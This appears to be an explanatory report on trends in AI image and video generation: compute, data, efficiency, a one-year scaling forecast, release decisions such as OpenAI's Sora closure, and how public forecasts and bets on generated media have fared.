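| Comparison | Task | Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 over Midjourney 5.2 | Following the prompt | 258 | 82% |
| DALL·E 3 over Midjourney 5.2 | Style | 43 | 56% |
| DALL·E 3 over Midjourney 5.2 | Coherent objects | 22 | 53% |
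| Gemini 3 Pro Image over Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Editing charts | 238 | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image over Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Rendering text | 201 | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image over Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | General text-to-image | 57 | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image over Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Visual design | 21 | 53% |

Both newer models were far ahead on tasks that need precision and only slightly ahead on general appearance. Someone who knew the method in advance might have guessed that pattern, but these comparisons can't show how much of each lead the method caused.

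None of the three main image methods was introduced in a leading product in the year to September 2024, and that year had the smallest gain on the Artificial Analysis scale of the four years compared. This fits the idea that new methods drive progress, but four years is a small sample, and the leader in September 2025 was ByteDance's Seedream 4.0, not OpenAI's model.

The steady view therefore describes the scores better than the methods behind them. Past arena gains already include the effect of new methods, so a forecaster who extrapolates those gains and then adds an allowance for new methods counts them twice. A scaling law fitted to one recipe, however, leaves out every method the developer has yet to adopt.

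## What do trends in compute, data and efficiency imply for the next year?

If recent trends continue, the reducible loss of image and video models should fall by about a third over the next year. That estimate is very uncertain, because the published evidence supports anything from 2% to 58%. Most developers keep their training compute secret, and researchers usually measure efficiency gains on small models. A company can also delay or withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with its video generator Sora in 2026.

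### Training compute

Epoch AI, a research organisation, fitted a trend to the training compute of 428 notable models released since 2010. Compute grew 4.7-fold a year, with a 90% range of 4.3 to 5.2. That rate covers every kind of AI, and language models dominate the recent entries. The table shows some of the image and video generators in the same data.

| Model | Date | Medium | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
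|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E | January 2021 | Images | 4.7 × 10²² |
| DALL·E 2 | April 2022 | Images | 3.4 × 10²³ |
| Stable Diffusion | April 2022 | Images | 5.0 × 10²² |
| Parti | June 2022 | Images | 5.1 × 10²³ |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | February 2024 | Images | 5.0 × 10²² |
| Movie Gen | October 2024 | Video | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

These estimates rise unevenly. Stable Diffusion 3 used about as much compute as DALL·E had three years earlier, and a tenth as much as Parti. Estimated compute grew 2.6-fold a year from DALL·E to Movie Gen, well below the rate for AI as a whole.

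Even that rate depends on an uncertain estimate of Movie Gen's training compute. In a separate list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI describes Movie Gen as slightly under that threshold. That would be about six times the figure in the table and would raise the growth rate to 4.2-fold a year.

Data on models released after Movie Gen are even scarcer. The 428 models include releases up to September 2025, but no dedicated image or video generator released after October 2024. For the threshold list, Epoch AI had to infer compute from quality. It judges that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, because Sora and Veo 2 did better than Movie Gen in preference tests and both companies have the hardware, but it labels these judgements speculative. A forecaster can't use them to test whether compute predicts quality, because Epoch AI assumed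 that it does when making them.

Generators built into language models are even harder to place on a trend. According to Epoch AI, the largest vision and language models used similar amounts of compute before 2020. Stand-alone vision models then fell behind, and the largest models now handle several media at once. GPT-4o used an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 75 times as much as Parti, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of that went into learning about images.

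Spending is easier to track than training runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending was tripling each year as of November 2026. This estimate covers the whole company, which can move chips between products.

### MAGI-2

One recent developer has published enough for a rough calculation. In August 2026 the Chinese company Sand.ai released MAGI-2 Preview, a research model that makes ten-second clips with sound. In November it released the full MAGI-2, which makes clips of up to 30 seconds. Both are mixtures of experts, so only the active parameters count towards the work done on each token. The company's announcement, *MAGI-2* (2026), gives these figures:

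| | MAGI-2 Preview | MAGI-2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | about 114 billion | 480 billion | 4.2× |
| Active parameters | about 6 billion | about 28 billion | 4.7× |
| Training tokens | about a third of MAGI-2's | 4 trillion | about 3× |
| Average arena score over four video tasks | 998.5 | 1,150.3 | +151.8 points |

The 6ND rule turns these into training compute:

1. For the preview, 6 × 6 billion × 1.33 trillion is about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP.
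2. For MAGI-2, 6 × 28 billion × 4 trillion is about 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP.
3. The second is 14 times the first.

The true figures are probably higher, because the rule leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with one another, which grows quickly with the length of a clip, and the calculation assumes that each model saw its data once. Even so, MAGI-2 may have used less compute than Movie Gen did two years earlier. It is also one of the best video models on Artificial Analysis, though news reports differ on its rank. 界面's *Sand.ai发布MAGI-2，1080P每秒0.5元* (2026) puts it first in the world, and 杨's *视频生成模型 MAGI-2 正式发布* (2026) puts it second.

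The fourteenfold increase in compute over three months mostly reflects how small Sand.ai's first model was, because the company built it to test its design before building a large one. The increase can't be extrapolated as a growth rate, since four such steps would multiply compute by about 38,000 in a year.

The cause of the increase in the arena score is also hard to identify. A lead of 151.8 points over the preview means winning about 71% of votes against it. But the company also added targeted post-training and a stage that enlarges the video to 1080p, neither of which is reflected in the pretraining loss. It reports "steady drops in validation loss" without publishing the values, so outsiders can't compare the loss with the votes.

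### Data

If compute grows 4.7-fold a year and a developer splits the increase evenly between model size and data, training data has to grow about 2.2-fold a year. Developers can add new footage or repeat what they have.

Some published training sets are modest. *Goku* (2025) describes 36 million captioned videos and 160 million captioned images as sufficient for "industry-level" models, and its own models have 2 and 8 billion parameters. In *Summer-22B*, Ryu and Han (2025) trained a video model from scratch at the company fal on about 50 million clips of at least 3.4 seconds each, or at least 47,000 hours in total.

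Much of the world's video makes bad training material, so the total stock would be a poor guide to how much developers can use. Ryu and Han first cut long videos at scene changes. They then removed slideshows, near-static shots, shaky footage, duplicates and clips with low aesthetic scores, and they had to keep clips of people talking to the camera from dominating the set. They report that preparing the data took more effort than any other part of the project. One large processing run used 200 graphics processors for about 100 hours.

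The law also limits the supply of data. Besnier and colleagues note that driving footage is expensive to collect and that privacy laws rule out gathering it freely from the web. Their 5,500 hours come from 28 countries, with faces and number plates blurred. Copyright is the larger question for general video, and we can't predict how courts and legislators will settle it by extrapolating trends.

The alternative is to repeat training data, and the driving study tested the limits of this. The researchers kept the length of training for their 135-million-parameter model fixed at 12.5 million clips but restricted the pool of footage from which those clips came.

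| Unique footage | Approximate passes over the footage | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5,500 hours | 2 | 0.0939 |
| 55 hours | 200 | 0.0980 |
| 5.5 hours | 2,000 | much higher |

Cutting the footage 100-fold raised the loss by only 4.4%. Besnier and colleagues suggest this is because flow matching mixes fresh random noise into a clip every time it appears, so the model never sees exactly the same example twice. An autoregressive generator has fixed targets and may run short of data sooner.

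Repetition at this level seems to do harm, although the researchers call it harmless. The increase of 0.0041 is nearly as large as the improvement of 0.0047 that they got by going from 1.1 to 9 billion parameters. A developer who trained on 1% of the footage would therefore lose most of what an eightfold larger model gains. With lighter repetition, in the main runs that made up to 4.5 passes over the full set, the loss kept following the power law.

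The test also used a small model. Larger models trained for longer will need more passes over the same footage, and Besnier and colleagues expect new data to matter again then. Over the coming year, a shortage of data looks unlikely to hold back general video models that can train on the same footage a few times, but it could hold back models for specialised subjects.

### Efficiency

Researchers often measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute different methods need to reach the same score. *Mirai* (2026) does this for two versions of a training method meant to make an autoregressive image generator account for parts of the picture it has not yet generated. The baseline, LlamaGen-B, takes 400 passes over the ImageNet photographs to reach a given FID.

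| Method | Passes needed | Extra compute per image | Saving in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai-I | 40 | 6.6% | 10 / 1.066 = 9.4× |
| Mirai-E | 80 | 38.2% | 5 / 1.382 = 3.6× |

Both savings are much larger than the twofold difference in training length that Dufour and colleagues traced to luck. But the visible improvement is smaller than the savings suggest. On the curve that Chickering and colleagues fitted to KID, a 9.4-fold saving is equivalent to a 22% better score at the same budget.

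To get a yearly rate, a forecaster needs models from different years. Two comparisons are possible with the compute estimates from Epoch AI:

- OpenAI's ADM, a diffusion model from May 2021, used about 6.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The best diffusion transformer from Peebles and Xie used about 6.0 × 10²⁰ and had a better FID on ImageNet. A tenfold saving in the 22 months between the listed dates is about 3.6-fold a year.
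- DALL·E 2 used about seven times as much compute as Stable Diffusion 3, which came out 22 months later. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, from the same family, beats DALL·E 2 by 217 points in Artificial Analysis's September 2026 ranking. That implies a saving of at least 2.8-fold a year, if the 3.5 version used no more compute than its predecessor.

Both figures are rough. Epoch AI estimated each model's compute separately, so an error in either estimate changes the ratio. Each figure also comes from comparing finished systems that differ in data and captions as well as training method. Still, both come to roughly threefold a year, one measured by an automatic score and the other by people's votes.

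### Do small-scale gains survive at full size?

A method that saves 90% of the compute on a small model may save much less on a large one. Few developers can afford to check, because a fair test requires training the large model both with and without the method.

Sand.ai compared two designs at full size by pretraining 480-billion-parameter models with equal compute, and 杨 reports that the chosen design sped up training by about 22%. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model picks the experts for each token, then sends the token to the processors that hold them. Traffic grows with the number of experts, and some processors sit idle while others are overloaded. MAGI-2 cuts each token into fixed slices, sends each slice to a fixed processor, and picks the experts there, so the traffic is constant and predictable.

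A 22% gain is much smaller than a 9.4-fold one, but the two measure different things. Sand.ai chose its design mainly to keep thousands of expert networks running smoothly across many machines, while *Mirai* aims to make a small model learn more from each image.

Experiments at fal give mixed evidence on whether improvements found in small models persist in larger ones. Ryu and Han tested models of 30 million to 1 billion parameters and found that the best training settings needed little adjustment for larger runs, but changes to network design made less difference than they had expected. If these results are typical, forecasters should expect the gains from careful tuning to hold at larger scales and give less weight to new architectures.

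Language models offer one longer test. The start-up Magic has trained its recipe at four budgets from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP, and its loss fell with each increase. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares that curve with other companies' models. To match DeepSeek V4 Pro, Magic needs 48 times less compute when loss is measured on private code, 45 times less on research papers, and 127 times less on mathematical reasoning. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, the saving ranges from 15-fold on mathematics to 47-fold on code. The efficiency gain between two models therefore depends on the test data, and for image models it probably depends on whether quality is scored by FID, CMMD or human votes.

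### Cost and price

Training a media model is still cheap by the standards of large AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that training DALL·E cost about $100,000 in 2021. Ryu and Han spent about $300,000 on their whole project, half of it on compute. Magic reports paying roughly $0.5 million for half as much compute as GPT-3 used. At that rate, the 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP calculated for MAGI-2 would cost about $2 million, although the total would also include experiments, data preparation and the computation that the 6ND rule leaves out.

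This makes compute growth in media less predictable, because money isn't the main constraint. A company that spends billions on chips could choose to train a video model 100 times larger than MAGI-2, and a trend fitted to past generators would not predict that choice.

Prices for users can fall quickly too. MAGI-2 costs 0.5 yuan per second of 1080p video, which 界面 reports is a tenth of the price of ByteDance's Seedance 2.5. A user could therefore make ten attempts with MAGI-2 for the price of one Seedance clip and keep the best. We can't infer the model's efficiency from its price, because a new entrant may accept losses to win customers.

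### A one-year forecast

A scaling law in compute turns these trends into a forecast. If compute grows by a factor g and efficiency by a factor e, then

new reducible loss = old reducible loss × (g × e)^(−α)

The formula treats better efficiency as extra compute, so a method that needs a third of the compute counts as tripling the budget. For the middle case, take 4.7 for compute growth, 3 for efficiency, and the exponent of 0.154 from the driving study:

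1. Multiply the growth factors: 4.7 × 3 = 14.1.
2. Raise the result to the power −0.154: 14.1^(−0.154) = 0.67.
3. Subtract from 1: the reducible loss falls by 33%.

In the next table, one input changes at a time while the others stay at their middle values. For compute, the low value is the growth from DALL·E to Movie Gen, and the high value is the step from MAGI-2 Preview to MAGI-2. For efficiency, the low value is Sand.ai's gain at full size, and the high value is the larger saving in *Mirai*, treated as if it carried over completely. The exponents are the lowest and highest that follow from the published fits for images and video.

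| Input | Low value | Fall in reducible loss | High value | Fall in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth | 2.6 | 27% | 14 | 44% |
| Efficiency growth | 1.2 | 23% | 9.4 | 44% |
| Exponent | 0.014 | 4% | 0.18 | 38% |
| All three together | – | 2% | – | 58% |

Most of the spread in the forecast comes from the exponent. Doubling growth from 14-fold to 28-fold raises the predicted fall only from 33% to 40%. Better estimates of secret training budgets would therefore narrow the forecast less than agreement on the exponent would.

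The low exponent comes from Chickering and colleagues' preferred fit. In the other fits, the exponent is between 0.15 and 0.18. (Where a study fits model size and data separately, with exponents a and b, the exponent for compute under the best split is ab/(a + b).) Chickering and colleagues' exponent is low because their fit has a near-zero floor. Almost all of the loss therefore counts as reducible, so only a small share of the reducible loss disappears each year. In Ge and colleagues' image fit, little of the loss is reducible, and a larger share of that part disappears each year.

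With 14.1-fold growth, the first image study implies a 3.6% fall in total loss and the second a fall of about 3.4%. This close match may be partly luck, because the two teams used different autoencoders and starting budgets. But it suggests that "a third of the reducible loss" is a less reliable figure than it sounds, and that forecasting total loss is safer over a single year. For the driving model, the same growth would cut total loss by about 10%.

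The formula has nothing to predict if a developer changes what the loss measures, for example by switching to a new autoencoder.

### What the forecast leaves out

A 33% fall in reducible loss does not correspond to a fixed improvement in picture quality. MAGI-2 offers the closest comparison, because its estimated compute grew by about the same factor as the middle case assumes. It won 71% of votes against the preview, but post-training and upscaling also contributed to that result.

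The driving study shows how much those later steps can matter. After pretraining, Besnier and colleagues tuned their 1.1-billion-parameter model for another 100,000 training steps and gave it the car's path as an extra input. They compared it with the untuned models on four versions of the Fréchet distance, where lower is better.

| Model | Images, Inception | Images, DINOv2 | Video, I3D | Video, VideoMAE |
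|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion parameters | 5.61 | 87.05 | 33.94 | 89.49 |
| 9 billion parameters | 4.91 | 60.81 | 37.16 | 75.86 |
| 1.1 billion parameters, tuned | 4.41 | 63.93 | 32.86 | 49.28 |

The tuned small model beats the untuned large one on three of the four scores. Part of its advantage comes from information about where the car will go, which makes the real footage easier to match. A forecast based on pretraining loss would still have wrongly ranked the large model above the small one.

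### Release decisions

Even a perfect forecast of what a company can build may not predict what the public can use. OpenAI's Sora app, for example, launched in September 2025 and went viral. In December, Disney pledged to invest $1 billion in OpenAI as part of a deal to bring Disney characters to the app. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down.

Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora was using a lot of compute when all the leading developers were short of it. The closure covered the app, the website and the service for programmers. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) adds that Sora was unprofitable, that OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock-market listing, and that ChatGPT would not offer video generation either. The app had also raised alarms in Hollywood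 and elsewhere (AP, 2026), but the reported reasons for closing it were commercial. The Disney deal also collapsed, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its powerful AI video app* (2026), which cites The Hollywood Reporter.

*OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives the closing dates as 26 April for the app and website and 24 September for programmers' access. Someone extrapolating from OpenAI's video models in December 2025 could have correctly predicted the company's compute, its methods and the models' loss, but still have been wrong about whether the product would stay available. OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year at the time, so growth in a company's total compute budget is weak evidence about what it will do in any one medium.

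A forecast for the best public video model would still have been valid after Sora 2 closed, because Google's Gemini Omni Flash passed Sora 2 Pro on Arena within months. But researchers can no longer run Sora 2 on new tests, so future comparisons with it will have to rely on its old scores.

When a release is restricted, it can be unclear when the model became public. Sand.ai opened applications for developer access to MAGI-2 in November 2026 but is serving strategic partners first, while individual creators can use the model through LibTV, a separate service. 魏 and 鲁 (2026), in *Sand.ai发布MAGI-2视频生成模型*, report that the company will publish the model's weights "as soon as possible" but give no date. A forecast that a model of this quality will be "available" by December 2026 could be right or wrong depending on whether "available" means developer access, use through a service such as LibTV,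 or published weights.

A delay between training and release reduces the improvement that the formula predicts only if it is longer than the delay for today's best public model. In the middle case, if the delay is six months longer, next year's best model reflects only half a year of progress, and the reducible loss falls by 18% instead of 33%. If the delay is ten months longer, the reducible loss falls by about 7%. GPT-4o's image generation was released ten months after it was announced, so a delay on that scale is realistic for one company. The whole industry would slip that far only if every competitor waited too.

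## How good have public forecasts of generated media been?

Public forecasts have usually been right that generated media would improve, but often wrong about how soon. Users of forecasting sites expected too much of image models in 2023, while AI researchers surveyed in 2022 thought it would take years for AI to do several tasks that a chatbot could do within months. The best-documented forecast is a three-year bet between a blogger and one of his readers.

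### A bet on five pictures

In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, noted that OpenAI's new DALL·E 2 model was bad at compositionality, or combining the parts of a prompt correctly. Given a prompt for a fox wearing lipstick next to an astronaut, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected such problems to go away after a few months of research. A commenter called Vitor replied that solving them properly "seems AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level intelligence.

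They bet $100 on five prompts, which Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) gives in full. In outline, they were:

1. Stained glass: a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth.
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat.
3. Digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail.
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick.
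5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

On 1 June 2025, Alexander would pick the best image model available and generate ten images for each prompt. He would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every detail. If the two disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide. The images could show robots instead of people, because some models of the time refused to draw humans.

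Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate the output of AI models, later served as a judge. The table shows the best score in each round.

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen (Google) | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 (Google) | 3 of 5 | Alexander, unofficially |
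| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern |

Alexander first declared victory after three months, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He judged that Imagen succeeded on three of the five prompts (the cat, the llama and the basketball) and that Google's Parti succeeded on two. Parti also produced a correct picture for a third prompt, but on its eleventh try, and only the first ten counted.

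Many readers objected, so Surge AI asked ten raters to judge each of Imagen's pictures. Nine raters accepted the best cat picture, but the ten split evenly on the llama, because the object at its rear looked more like a globe than a bell. No rater thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer, and most of the balls were closer to orange than red. Alexander accepted the ruling and let the bet continue.

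Edwin Chen of Surge AI gave the second ruling on 8 January 2024, in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. DALL·E 3 passed two of the five prompts, with nine correct images out of ten for the cat and two out of ten for the farmer. It produced no correct images for the other three prompts, although two of the fox pictures came close. All 50 of Midjourney's images failed.

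By December 2024, Imagen 3 had drawn the llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander thought three of the five prompts had passed, but he couldn't reach Chen for a ruling, so he waited for the deadline. On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o, which generates images inside a language model, got all five prompts right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, accepting the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

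Alexander's three-year bet was right, but his original guess of a few months was far too short. The interim scores were little help in predicting the timing. Image models passed their first prompt within three months, and at that rate they would have passed a third prompt by March 2023. The second took another 16 months, and at that slower rate they would have passed the third in May 2025, just before the deadline.

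### The forecasts for 2023

Alexander also ran a forecasting contest with fifty questions about 2023, including whether an image model would win the bet that year to Chen's satisfaction. No model did. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community prediction of 90% from 85 forecasters. The prediction is undated and the question was open from 22 December 2022 to the end of 2023, so the 90% could be a forecast for the whole year or for its last few days.

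Two figures from Manifold, a market where people bet play money, are easier to date. In *2023 prediction evaluations*, a trader describes betting against success in mid-February 2023, when another user was offering to buy "yes" at 71%. The trader also reports that the price was 62% after the year had ended, while traders were waiting for Chen's verdict. Alexander's account of the bet cites what is evidently the same 62% figure.

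The 62% was therefore mostly a forecast of how Chen would rule, because the models of 2023 already existed and anyone with access could run the five prompts. One trader bet on "no" because Chen's first ruling was so strict. The trader later generated two images for each prompt with DALL·E 3 and found one clear pass and one borderline case.

A simple way to score these forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On this question, a forecast of 90% scores 0.81 and one of 71% scores 0.50, so both did worse than a forecast of 50% would have.

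That is only one question, and even a well-calibrated forecaster will be wrong on a tenth of the events they call 90% likely. Across all fifty questions, Metaculus did better than 99.5% of contestants and Manifold better than 89%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024). Forecasters who did well overall still expected image models to pass this test too early. They were off by a little over a year, since OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025.

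The record doesn't show that people forecast better three years ahead than one year ahead. Someone who bets on success "by June 2025" also wins if success comes in 2023, so a longer deadline is always at least as safe for the optimist. In January 2024, Surge AI was still confident that a model would meet the bet's terms by 2025, and it was right. Its forecast is more impressive than Alexander's in one way, because DALL·E 3 had just failed and less than half of the original time was left.

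Another forecast for 2023 concerned spelling. In March, a Manifold user prompted Midjourney for a building with a neon sign that said "Pizza", and only 1 of 20 images counted as a success. In Manifold's *Midjourney can create correct text in images by 12/1/2023* (2023), traders bet on whether at least 10 of 20 images would spell the word correctly by 1 December. Midjourney didn't reach that threshold, and one trader called the market's history an example of the site's bias towards AI.

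### Did the bet measure the right thing?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, agrees that Alexander won. But he argues in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that passing five prompts does not show that image models have mastered composition. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and developers could have trained on similar examples.

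Marcus gave GPT-4o a new prompt asking for five characters in a row on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. All four attempts failed. In the first, the man had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel.

Memorisation can't explain all of GPT-4o's success, however, because it also succeeded on a variation that Marcus made up, in which a scientist at a nightclub holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. Marcus's failed prompt is harder because it has more requirements, and several of them, such as the number of heads on a bear, contradict nearly all the training pictures.

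Alexander found a similar limit when he asked GPT-4o for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. Most of these elements come from the original five prompts, but GPT-4o couldn't get the whole combination quite right. He compares this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and suggests that a model could avoid the problem by drawing part of the picture, checking the prompt and then continuing.

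Developers have since moved in that direction with models that plan an image before drawing it. GPT-Image-2 beats GPT-Image-1 on GenEval's tests of position and colour, but GenEval's prompts are much simpler than Marcus's, so its scores probably overstate how often a current model would draw his five characters correctly.

Marcus predicts that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He and Alexander have no agreed test for "easy", so they could see the same pictures and still disagree about the result. Marcus reports finding half a dozen clear failures in GPT-4o in under an hour. Repeating that search on the best model of December 2027, with the same time limit, would be a fair test of the forecast.

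### When researchers expected songs and video

Surveys of AI researchers provide a longer record. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 researchers in mid-2016 about when AI would reach various milestones. Four of the milestones involve generated sound or video:

- **Top 40 song:** "Compose a song that is good enough to reach the US Top 40", with the complete song as an audio file.
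- **Imitation:** produce a song that "experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new song by Taylor Swift", or a similar imitation of another artist.
- **New camera angle:** watch a short video, build a 3D model, and make a realistic video of the same scene from a very different angle.
- **Reading aloud:** turn a written passage into a recording that an expert listener can't tell from a voice actor's.

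The table gives the dates by which the researchers thought success had a 50% chance. The last two columns come from Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, which compares the 2016 survey with a repeat in 2022.

| Milestone | 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues | 2016 survey, Alexander | 2022 survey, Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 song | late 2027 | 2026 | 2029 |
| Imitation | early 2027 | 2026 | 2027 |
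| New camera angle | about January 2028 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Reading aloud | mid-2025 | 2026 | 2027 |

The two versions of the 2016 results probably differ because they combine the answers differently. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found where the average reached 50%. Alexander seems to use the median answer. The dates he gives from the 2016 survey for these four milestones are all exactly ten years after it, and three of the dates from the 2022 survey are exactly five years after it, which suggests that many respondents picked a round number.

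Researchers surveyed in 2022 gave dates for other tasks that were much too late. By Alexander's count, nine of the survey's milestones had happened by 2023, all earlier than the respondents expected. An AI had met the poker milestone in 2019, but the typical answer in 2022 was 2027. ChatGPT met five more within about three months of the survey, although the respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. None of these was a media task, but the errors are a reason to suspect that the dates for songs and video were also too late.

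*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a third survey, of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. For the 32 tasks also in the previous survey, the expected date moved one year earlier on average. AI Impacts, which ran the surveys, summarises the forecast for a convincing Taylor Swift imitation as "within five years", or by about 2028.

The wording of a question can change forecasts more than a year of progress does. Half of the researchers surveyed gave the year in which a milestone would reach a certain probability, and the other half gave the probability for a certain year. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task 17 years away, while the second group's put it 34 years away. The published dates combine both groups' answers.

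It is also hard to say which media milestones AI has reached. One table in Alexander's essay lists the new-camera-angle milestone as met in 2021, and two others list it as not yet met. The question didn't include a standard for how realistic the video had to be or how different the angle had to be.

In November 2025, "Walk My Walk", credited to the AI act Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. That chart counts only paid downloads in one genre, so a song needs far fewer buyers to top it than to enter the US Top 40. But chart success also depends on promotion, and the survey asks only whether a song is good enough. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a task counted as feasible if a leading lab could build a system for it within a year, even if no lab chose to. By that standard, the 2022 survey's forecast of 2029 for a Top 40 song already looks too late.

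### From ten-second clips to whole films

Alexander's contest for 2023 also asked about generated video. The clips had to be at least ten seconds long but didn't have to be good. In February 2023, the trader in *2023 prediction evaluations* raised the Manifold price to 85%, and Metaculus was in the low 90s. The question resolved "yes", though the trader thought that year's videos were disappointing and of little use.

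This forecast was correct but easy. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Google's Imagen Video seemed to have met the condition in 2022, before the contest began. Forecasters could get the answer right without predicting any progress if they knew what already existed.

*Manifold Creator*, Alexander's list of his prediction markets, includes a much harder question that is still open: whether AI will be able to generate a full, high-quality film from a prompt in early 2028. In June 2026, the market had 4,463 traders and its price implied a 32% chance. MAGI-2 can generate at most 30 seconds per clip, so a 90-minute film would need 180 of its clips, with consistent faces, voices and story across all of them.

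Much of the uncertainty is about what would count as success. One reader of Astral Codex Ten takes "high quality" to mean the standard of a film studio, in any style the user asks for, and thinks a film in which characters' haircuts change from scene to scene would clearly fail. Someone else might accept a watchable animated film with a few such mistakes. A program could also split one prompt into hundreds of smaller ones, generate many versions of each scene, and edit the best together, and a trader who expects such a system by 2028 still has to guess whether it would count.

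### How the rules change the answer

The number of attempts can matter as much as the model's ability. Soon after making the bet, Vitor realised that taking the best of ten images was too generous, as he wrote in the comments on a post by Marcus in 2022. Manifold's *Will an AI image generation model successfully generate a proper chess board* was much stricter, requiring the pieces to be in their correct starting positions in nine out of ten images made from a single prompt.

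The table shows how likely a model is to pass one prompt under each rule, assuming each image has the same independent chance of being right.

| Chance that one image is right | Bet: at least 1 of 10 | Pizza sign: at least 10 of 20 | Chess board: at least 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 25% | 94% | 1.4% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 59% | 1.1% |
| 75% | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 24% |
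| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 74% |

A model that is right a quarter of the time would nearly always pass under the bet's rule and almost never under the other two. DALL·E 3 passed the farmer prompt with two good images out of ten, a success rate too low for someone who needs the right picture on the first attempt. GPT-4o passed all five prompts on the first try, which is much stronger evidence of reliability than the score of 5 out of 5 alone.

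Repeated testing can make a strict rule easier to satisfy. The creator of the Pizza question could test Midjourney once a day and resolve the question as "yes" after any success. If each image had a 25% chance of success, the model would have a 1.4% chance of passing on a given day, but about a 75% chance of passing at least once in 100 daily tests. A question should therefore state how many times the judge will run the test and how many images count each time.

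The judge's standard needs to be public too. Surge AI's first review included an exercise in which raters looked at a picture and guessed the prompt. A picture can match its prompt but still fail that exercise if a detail is too small for anyone to mention. The trader who bet against success in 2023 saw the exercise as a stricter standard than matching the prompt, and expected Chen to apply it. The second prompt was also ambiguous, since either the man or the cat could be wearing the top hat. Most raters chose the cat, but the bet's terms could have specified which was meant.

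Naming a judge helps only if that person is available when a ruling is needed. The bet named Gwern as judge, but Chen made both interim rulings and couldn't be reached for a third. Rules about which systems qualify can also go out of date. The chess question excluded "other layers or post-processing", which made sense for a model that turns a prompt directly into a picture. It's much less clear how to apply that rule to a product that plans the picture, checks the result and corrects it before showing it to the user.

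Publishing the exact prompts makes a bet easy to check, but also gives developers years to train on them. Forecasters could avoid this by having the judge write the prompts at the start and keep them secret until the deadline. They could publish a few example prompts of the same difficulty, with pictures that would pass and fail, so that both sides know what they are betting on.
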